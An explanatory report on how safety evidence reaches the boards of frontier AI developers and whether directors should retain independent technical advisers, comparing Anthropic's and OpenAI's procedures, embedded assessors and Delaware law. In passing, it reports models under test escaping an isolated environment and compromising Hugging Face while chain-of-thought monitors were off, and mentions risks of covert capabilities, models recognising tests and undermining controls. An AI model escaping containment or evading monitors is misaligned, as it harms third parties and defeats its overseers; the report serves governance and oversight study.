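# Independent technical advisers to the boards of frontier AI developers

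## How safety information reaches the directors of AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. At some of them, the board of directors can stop the release of a model it thinks is too dangerous. To use that power well, directors need to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how certain both assessments are. Nearly everything they learn about this comes from the company's executives, who are also responsible for getting products released.

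One proposed remedy is a board adviser, a technical expert or firm that the directors choose themselves. The adviser interprets the evidence for the directors, answers to them rather than to management, and has no vote. Boards already hire their own lawyers and bankers when they doubt that management's advisers are adequate. Whether they should also hire their own machine-learning and security experts depends first on what safety information they receive now, who provides it, and when in the decision process it arrives.

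### What a board does, and why it reads summaries

A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees how management handles the rest. Some directors are also executives, and others are independent. Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), independent directors are not employees or members of management and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement.

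Independent directors usually have other work. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the group of directors that oversees model safety, would become an independent committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members. The chair, Zico Kolter, directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone was a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony Corporation. The committee was strong by the standards of corporate boards, but only one of the four was a machine-learning academic. A director who runs a department or a company does not have weeks to spend on one model's test results.

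The documents are also long. Anthropic periodically writes a Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risks of its models. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). More than sixty of those pages concern misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In that section, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its verdict on eight numbered claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A one-page summary has room for the verdict but not for the eight claims, so a director who wants to know which claim is weakest must read the full report or ask someone who has.

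### From a test score to a judgement of risk

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. For instance, the biology tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work.

The score depends heavily on elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its record of changes to its safety policy that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the result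 of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

A safety assessment is the company's overall judgement of a model's risk, based on evaluations, safeguards, security and past incidents. Two competent teams could reach different assessments from the same evaluation scores, because they must also judge who would misuse the model and how long the safeguards would hold them off.

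A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions, and on who decides. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and can amend it.

### Anthropic: management decides, then tells the board

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development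 and deployment.

The directors become involved only after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. The two then "promptly" share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The Trust's trustees can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they are not the board and do not run the company. Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. An April 2026 change to the policy entitled the Trust to regular briefings on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses, and let it call for an outside review of a Risk Report.

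Anthropic makes no matching promise of regular technical briefings to the board. Directors get a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any breach the company has substantiated that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be among those who receive it. The policy sets a minimum, so directors may well hear a good deal more in practice.

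The package gives directors better material for oversight than most boards could expect. It includes both the report and the criticisms that staff made of it, so a determined reader can see where colleagues disagreed. Its weakness is that directors learn of a decision after management has made it. They can still object, ask questions and eventually help to replace the chief executive, but reversing a deployment is harder than withholding consent to one. A director who objects also has to make the case for change, whereas if the board's consent were needed first, management would have to make the case for going ahead.

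Developers sometimes argue that their models add little to the danger because other companies' models would impose much the same danger anyway, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to move forward, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company has concluded that the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain the benefits of carrying on.

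Directors are asked for consent when marginal risk plays a "major role" in a report's argument, but no one is explicitly assigned to decide whether it does. The people who draft and approve the report also frame its argument. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, the report goes to directors for information. If they conclude that it is high but that rivals would impose it regardless, the report goes to directors for consent. Whether the board gets a vote can therefore depend on a technical judgement that the board did not make. For redactions, by contrast, Anthropic lets the board or the Trust decide for itself that the public version of a report leaves out too much.

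When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. One reason it gave was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. That reason is fair for boards as they are now, but weaker for a board with its own technical advisers.

Safety information can also arrive late. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its safeguards, during which its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), adds that the company downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Nobody need have lied in February, but a director who relied on that month's report until August was relying on a verdict the company would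 later revise down. Outside readers depend on the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

### OpenAI: an internal group, then leadership, then a committee with a veto

Safety reporting at OpenAI starts with automated tests, which every model covered by the Preparedness Framework must undergo before deployment. Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

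The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and any notable limitations of the information.

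The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The group is expert but not independent of the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, can renew the members' one-year terms, and can decide without the group taking part.

Directors become involved at the next step, through the SSC. Under the Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The Framework does not require the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report to be sent to the committee routinely, but OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, that the committee would continue to receive regular reports on technical assessments, and that it would meet regularly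 with the safety and security teams. Those meetings matter because they give directors contact with people below the top executives. Even so, the committee will probably first learn about a new model from leadership's briefing, and directors have to suspect that something is missing before they know to ask for it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has considerable power to act on the information it receives. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, while its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The California Attorney General agreed not to object to the change, on terms set out in a memorandum that both sides signed. Three paragraphs of the memorandum deal with the SSC.

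Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, not the company. A contract between the two must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models.

The memorandum assigned the post of chair to Kolter. The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and so would not otherwise receive the company board's papers. Paragraph 10 allows the chair to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything regularly shared with that board, and any other information the board receives about the safety and security of AI.

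Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority.

Under paragraph 8, moreover, directors dealing with safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

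On paper this is a stronger position than that of Anthropic's board, which ordinarily hears after the fact. The information right is narrower than the veto, though. It entitles the chair to see what the company's directors see. If management has not put a finding before those directors, paragraph 10 does not reach it, and the committee must fall back on its power to demand reports. (The memorandum also lets the nonprofit call on company staff and research, a right that matters more to the question of hiring help.)

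In Version 2 of the Framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, the highest danger level. On August 18, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after a model called Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Version 2 contains no worked-out safeguards for the Critical level and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified some.

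It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten Preparedness Framework, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the decision path in version 2. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

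There is also some doubt about who at OpenAI now assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute matters to directors because a committee that can demand a report needs to know who is left to write it.

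### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Much less is public about the other large developers. The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework send plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal councils. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework leaves the release decision to a leadership team. The 2025 risk management framework of xAI, which became SpaceXAI, provides for "risk owners" on the staff. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, none of these describes how findings reach the parent company's directors, so an outsider cannot tell from them what those directors receive or when. All three companies may have changed their procedures since publishing these frameworks.

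### How a true summary can mislead

Suppose that the directors of an invented company receive this note about an invented model.

> Model K scored below our threshold for dangerous biology on all nine automated evaluations. Outside specialists found no universal jailbreak in two weeks of testing. The internal safety group recommends release. We ask the board to note the plan to launch on Thursday.

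Every sentence is true. Now suppose that the files behind the note hold the following.

Staff ran eleven evaluations, but the note covers only the nine "automated" ones. It omits two studies in which beginners planned laboratory work with the model's help. In one of them, the beginners did about as well as trained biologists. Whoever wrote the note may not have meant to hide anything. They were cutting forty pages to four sentences, and the automated tests had the clearest numbers.

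The wording also leaves out important details. A universal jailbreak is a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards on every subject. The specialists found none, but they found six narrower tricks, two of which worked on questions about pathogens. The best score described as "below our threshold" was 78, against a threshold of 80, and the version of the model tested lacked the search tools that customers will have. The safety group recommends release, but its only biologist objected in writing.

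Risk ratings leave out information that directors may need. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A director who sees only the new rating learns that the risk is low, but not that the rating went up or why.

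The note reaches directors on Tuesday evening. Staff have begun to rerun the biology tests with the search tools switched on, and they expect results the following Monday, four days after launch. On Tuesday they can still accurately write that no automated test has crossed the threshold. A director would probably ask to delay the launch by four days if they knew about the rerun, but would otherwise have no reason to. Staff also ask the board only to "note" the plan, which does not invite questions.

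Any director can ask what is missing from the page, which version of the model the staff tested and what work is still running, but the answers are harder to use. Judging whether search tools would have raised a score of 78 past 80 takes experience of running such tests, and in this example everybody with that experience works for management.

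## Deciding whether the board needs its own adviser

A board that wants somebody with that experience on its own side can elect an expert as a director, hire permanent staff, build up internal audit, rely on the outside evaluators who already work with the company, or retain an adviser. Most people who have called for better-informed boards had other measures in mind, so it is easy to overstate the support for board advisers.

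### Who has proposed what

The idea that outside directors should have their own experts goes back at least to 1972, when Arthur Goldberg, a former US Supreme Court justice, sat on the board of the airline TWA. Goldberg thought outside directors depended too heavily on what management chose to show them. He wanted a committee of these directors to have a small, independent staff of experts who would answer to the board. TWA's board turned him down, and he resigned. As with a board adviser, directors would have hired the experts, but Goldberg wanted a permanent staff to help oversee the whole business.

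In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argued that directors of large public companies have too little information, too few resources and too little reason to challenge management. They proposed adding a few directors like those whom private-equity firms place on company boards, who have a large financial stake in the company and analysts to support them. The plan adds directors rather than an independent adviser, and their staff would mostly examine business strategy. The incentives are also poorly suited to safety decisions, because a large financial stake gives a director a reason to want the product released.

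*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, points out that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. It lists advising the directors as one of several jobs an ethics board might do, along with overseeing model releases and reviewing the company's risk management. But an ethics board is a standing panel with a broad remit, and it may serve management as much as the directors.

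When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) promised to retain and consult outside safety, security and technical experts to support the committee's work. It named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. The company, not the committee, would retain them, and Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security. The committee was also not yet independent. Its directors included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior technical staff also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and security. It is unclear what became of the promise after the committee became independent that September, or whether either man ever briefed the directors without management present.

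The clearest call for something like a board adviser appears to be the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories include public-interest lawyers and a former OpenAI employee. The campaign argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees at the frontier of a fast-moving technology, and that OpenAI should give its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) resources, including "full-time staff and consulting experts". It did not say who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see.

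Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any dedicated staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The SSC could still have hired a consultant without disclosing it. But testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial is consistent with the finding. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, was asked whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research and indicated that it did not. He said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. Safety research is different from oversight, but his answer does not suggest that he thinks the Foundation needs its own technical capacity.

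Under their agreements with OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware may hire their own experts, at OpenAI's expense, to evaluate a change of control and certain other changes that would affect the nonprofit's rights.

### Electing an expert instead

Some sceptics would say that a board short of technical knowledge should elect a director who has it. Because directors vote, the rest of the board has to take an expert director's views into account, whereas it could ignore a consultant's. Directors also owe legal duties to the organisation, while an adviser's obligations come mostly from a contract. A director can also attend board meetings without having to negotiate access.

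OpenAI has twice put a technical expert on its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on evaluations of frontier models for the US government. He is a voting member of the Foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

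Few people are better equipped than Christiano to read a safety assessment critically, and he seems unlikely to approve one without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

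There is also some evidence that the committee can act without a known adviser. Kolter testified in the same trial in May 2026, before Christiano joined, that the SSC had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, and that many other delays had followed simply because it asked for more information before its final review. He also said it had met no pushback when it used its authority. As Not For Private Gain points out, the public does not know which models these were or what worried the directors, so it is hard to tell whether they caught a subtle technical problem or an obvious gap in the paperwork.

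But expert directors are as short of time as any others. Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, where he has promised to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He and Kolter both come from machine learning, whereas the evidence for a single model may depend on virology or network security. In the invented case of Model K, the directors most needed to hear from a biologist.

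An expert director can also end up both analysing the evidence for the board and voting on it. If the other directors rely on this colleague's reading, nobody on the board can check it. With an adviser, the expert director can test their reading against someone else's, and the board keeps the analysis separate from the vote. An expert director and an adviser therefore work together better than the objection implies. Expert directors are also best able to choose an adviser and notice poor work.

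### Staff and auditors

Permanent staff of the kind Goldberg wanted would fix the shortage of time. They would remember what management told the board about the previous model, and directors could call them at short notice. But a staff of two or three cannot cover biology, cybersecurity and machine learning in any depth, so they would still need outside specialists. After a few years, they may also come to see themselves as colleagues of the people they check.

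OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires the company to supply the Foundation with personnel and resources at no cost, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. The Foundation could staff the SSC this way, but an employee on loan who expects to return to the company would probably find it hard to tell directors that the company's safety case is weak.

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), argued that AI developers should set one up. The team could find risk-management practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the level of risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that such a team adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual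 auditors are good enough to spot problems.

An audit is the right tool for some failures. Anthropic trusted its bioweapon classifiers, for instance, but they were not running on some traffic. An adviser who read the company's account of the classifiers would probably have found it convincing, while an auditor who checked which traffic passed through them could have found the gap.

OpenAI had a similar failure. In July 2026 it disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and compromised the systems of at least one other company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, had not run on the evaluations involved. Again, the most useful question was whether the monitors were switched on. According to Not For Private Gain, it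 is not public whether OpenAI had told the SSC about earlier containment failures. Not For Private Gain also found no public confirmation of who sits on the company's Audit and Risk Committee, the kind of committee internal auditors need to report to.

An independent financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow accounting standards. An auditor of AI safety has much less to go on, because there is no accepted standard for how well a developer must elicit a model's abilities or how low the remaining risk must be. The auditor can, however, check whether a company kept its own rules. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. By design, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could correctly find that Anthropic wrote its Risk Report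 on time, gathered internal feedback and sent everything to the board, even if the report underestimated the risk.

### Relying on outside evaluators

Another objection is that developers already let in outside experts, some with more access than a part-time adviser is ever likely to get. If the best evaluators in the field already work on site, paying another expert to read summaries of the same material may seem wasteful.

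Anthropic's version of independent technical advice began with external review of its Risk Reports. Section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

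Both conditions must hold, and the first is hard to meet. Shortly after Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, said that limiting independent review to such narrow conditions would in effect leave the company "grading its own homework". Anthropic has since changed the rules to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. It has also brought in reviewers when the policy did not require them.

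A board choosing an adviser could borrow most of Anthropic's requirements for its reviewers. Anthropic chooses them, but must consult the board and obtain the Trust's approval. Reviewers need significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including how such evaluations can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the people who do the review, nor anyone above them may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have a relative, partner or housemate who works there.

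The reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions. They assess whether it contains enough information and how sound its reasoning is, and they say where they disagree and what would reduce the risk further. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

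The review timetable is less useful to directors than to the public. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Directors might therefore read the criticism five weeks after the report, by which time management has already made its decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

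One provision comes close to giving the board an adviser. If the Trust requests a review, it can be private. An outside expert then reads the almost complete report and writes for a small audience, without having to cut material that rivals could use. But the Trust is not the board, and Anthropic still proposes the reviewer. The policy gives directors no matching right to request a review whenever they want one.

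In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began hosting embedded assessors, members of an outside evaluation body who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The six members of the METR team have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require some redactions.

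METR's first results under high access show how much such a team can offer a board. METR saw Anthropic's private report and extensive other data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Directors would want to hear about that second judgement, which an overall verdict of "low" does not reveal. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered.

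The public also saw only part of the basis for METR's conclusions. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. That arrangement is reasonable for the public, but it makes the published report a poor briefing for directors, who could lawfully see the redacted evidence and would need someone to interpret it. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

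OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has the longest published term. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

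The terms limit what the assessors can learn from staff and what they can do with it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

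Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

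Outside evaluators therefore meet much of the need for an adviser, especially at Anthropic. Their job, however, is not to serve the directors. They investigate questions they have agreed with the company, over weeks or months, and report to the company and the public. METR did write private reports for the developers that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a report to a company reaches its directors only if someone passes it on. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when publication could help attackers, but a director about to vote needs to know about a problem before anyone has fixed it.

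| Option | Who chooses the people | Who sees the raw evidence | Who hears the result | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board adviser | Directors | The adviser, as far as the board can secure access | Directors | Normally nothing |
| Expert director, such as Kolter or Christiano | The Foundation | The director, on request and as time allows | Fellow directors | Very little, apart from Kolter's testimony in court |
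| Permanent board staff | Directors, unless the company lends its own employees | The staff, as far as the board can secure access | Directors | Normally nothing |
| Internal audit | Usually management, with the board's audit committee involved | Auditors employed by the company | The board and management | Normally nothing |
| Outside audit, such as Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Anthropic | The auditor, mainly records of procedure | The company; the policy names no other recipient | The policy does not promise publication |
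| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval | Reviewers see the almost complete report and can ask questions, with no right to the underlying data | The company and the public, or a smaller group if the review is private | The review, without confidential details |
| Embedded assessors at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's team, through internal tools | The company and the public | METR's conclusions, with some evidence redacted |
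| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Each team, within an agreed scope | The company and the public; at Goodfire, mainly OpenAI's researchers | Reports with some evidence redacted |

### What a second opinion costs

A sceptic may accept that the other options leave a gap and still think an adviser would do more harm than good. A frontier developer makes many decisions under competitive pressure. If each one has to wait for another expert to review it, the company loses time to rivals who may be less careful. Management might respond by bringing the board fewer decisions, or by bringing them later, when delay does the most harm.

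The SSC's record suggests that developers can tolerate some delay. Kolter said the committee has delayed several models, and he reported no resistance. The delay also depends on when the adviser starts work. An adviser who starts reading when the release papers arrive will delay the release, while one who follows the evaluations as staff run them may need only a day or two at the end. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes a related argument about external testing. Outsiders often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

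Still, a faster opinion is less thorough. An adviser with two days can check whether a summary leaves out an important test, but cannot repeat the test. Directors who want a review as deep as METR's would need to allow closer to the amount of time METR takes.

Damage to working relations is a more serious objection. An executive may reasonably see the appointment of a second expert as a sign that the board no longer trusts the first. Staff who expect a hostile reader may write more guardedly, remove their doubts from drafts and copy in the lawyers, which would leave the board knowing less than before. Goldberg's experience at TWA shows that a board may also refuse even to try having its own adviser.

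It probably helps to appoint the adviser in a quiet period and for every major decision, so that nobody sees the appointment as an accusation. Anthropic's experience with reviewers is also mildly encouraging, because the company has kept inviting METR back and gave it more access while METR continued to publish disagreements. But METR's work also earns Anthropic public credit, which a confidential adviser's work would not, and there is little evidence from AI developers about how executives would treat such an adviser.

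Directors may also defer to the adviser instead of using their own judgement. Busy directors who do not understand elicitation may be relieved to pay someone who does, and vote as the adviser suggests. If the release later goes badly, they could cite the advice in their defence. Deferring in this way would move the decision from executives, who are accountable to the board, to a consultant who is accountable only for the quality of the advice.

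Even without a vote, an adviser who interprets the evidence for the board will often settle its decision. But directors who cannot assess a technical summary already defer to the management team that wrote it, and a second reading at least lets them see where the experts disagree and ask why. The danger of deferring too readily is greatest when the adviser and management agree, because directors may then stop asking questions even though both may have missed the same problem. An adviser who depends on management for future work may also lean towards agreeing. Directors can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by asking for the evidence against a release as well as a recommendation.

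### When each option is the better choice

A board should first ask whether a different reading of the evidence would change anything it does. The SSC can halt a release, so a mistake in its understanding has direct consequences. Anthropic's directors usually hear of a decision after management has made it. An adviser could then strengthen their objections but not give them a say, so they might do better to seek earlier notice first. The exception is a Risk Report that needs the board's approval because it relies on marginal risk analysis. Directors would then have to judge claims about several companies' models, which is difficult enough that independent help would be well worth paying for.

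If no director can put a precise technical question to management, the board should give its next free seat to a technical expert. Until then, it will struggle to brief an adviser or to judge whether an answer is good or merely fluent. One expert is not enough when the evidence spans several fields, but the board can hire advisers to cover the fields its directors don't know.

Permanent staff make sense when a board needs advice continuously. A board that reads a Risk Report two to four times a year can manage with an adviser on call. A committee that approves releases, follows incidents and oversees training probably needs at least one full-time person who remembers earlier cases, with specialists to draw on. For the SSC, both parts of the request in Not For Private Gain seem right.

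Internal audit is better than an adviser when directors accept the design of a safeguard but doubt whether it is running. Internal auditors have the time and standing access to check every system, and they might catch faults like the classifier gap and the missing monitors. Outside audit is better when a regulator or investor wants assurance that the company followed a fixed rule. It will be more useful to directors once accepted standards cover the substance of a safety assessment as well as the procedure.

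External reviewers and embedded assessors are better when the public needs grounds for confidence, or when a question takes months of work inside the company. An adviser whose reports are confidential can give outsiders little confidence. A board adviser is better when directors face a vote within days, when the dispute turns on a specialised point, or when management has a large stake in the answer. All three conditions applied to Model K. An adviser who had telephoned the evaluation team on Tuesday evening might have learned of the rerun in time for the directors to move the launch, whereas a published review would have come weeks later.

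Before hiring an adviser, a board whose company has embedded assessors should ask whether they would brief the directors privately. The assessors may decline because the question is outside their agreed scope, or because they don't want to receive confidential information that would restrict what they publish. If they will answer the directors' own questions before a vote, without management in the room, the board may not need a separate adviser.

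## The power to hire, pay and rely on an adviser

A board that wants an adviser needs the authority to sign the contract, money that management cannot withhold, and some assurance that directors may safely act on the advice. Most of the law on these points comes from Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are incorporated. SpaceXAI is the exception, since SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

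### Who can approve the hire

Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. A full board can hire a virologist by a majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting, unless the company's charter or bylaws require a larger vote.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. Four votes are a majority, so these independent directors could hire an adviser over management's objections. Management would know about it, however, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board.

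A committee is in a weaker position than the full board because it can use the board's powers only as far as the bylaws or the resolution that created it allow. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its powers from a written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed on September 15, 2024. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General quotes the part of the consent about overseeing and reviewing safety practices, and contains nothing about hiring advisers. If the rest of the consent doesn't cover hiring advisers either, the SSC would have to argue that a power to oversee includes a power to get help. That argument is probably right, but it would be better to settle the question before the week of a launch.

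### When directors may rely on an expert

Directors owe the company loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally leave a decision alone if directors made it honestly, without a conflict of interest and with adequate information. Under Section 141(e), directors and committee members are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, on what its officers, employees or committees tell them, or on an outside expert. Section 141 also applies to nonprofit corporations without stock, so it covers the members of the SSC. It does not cover Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors.

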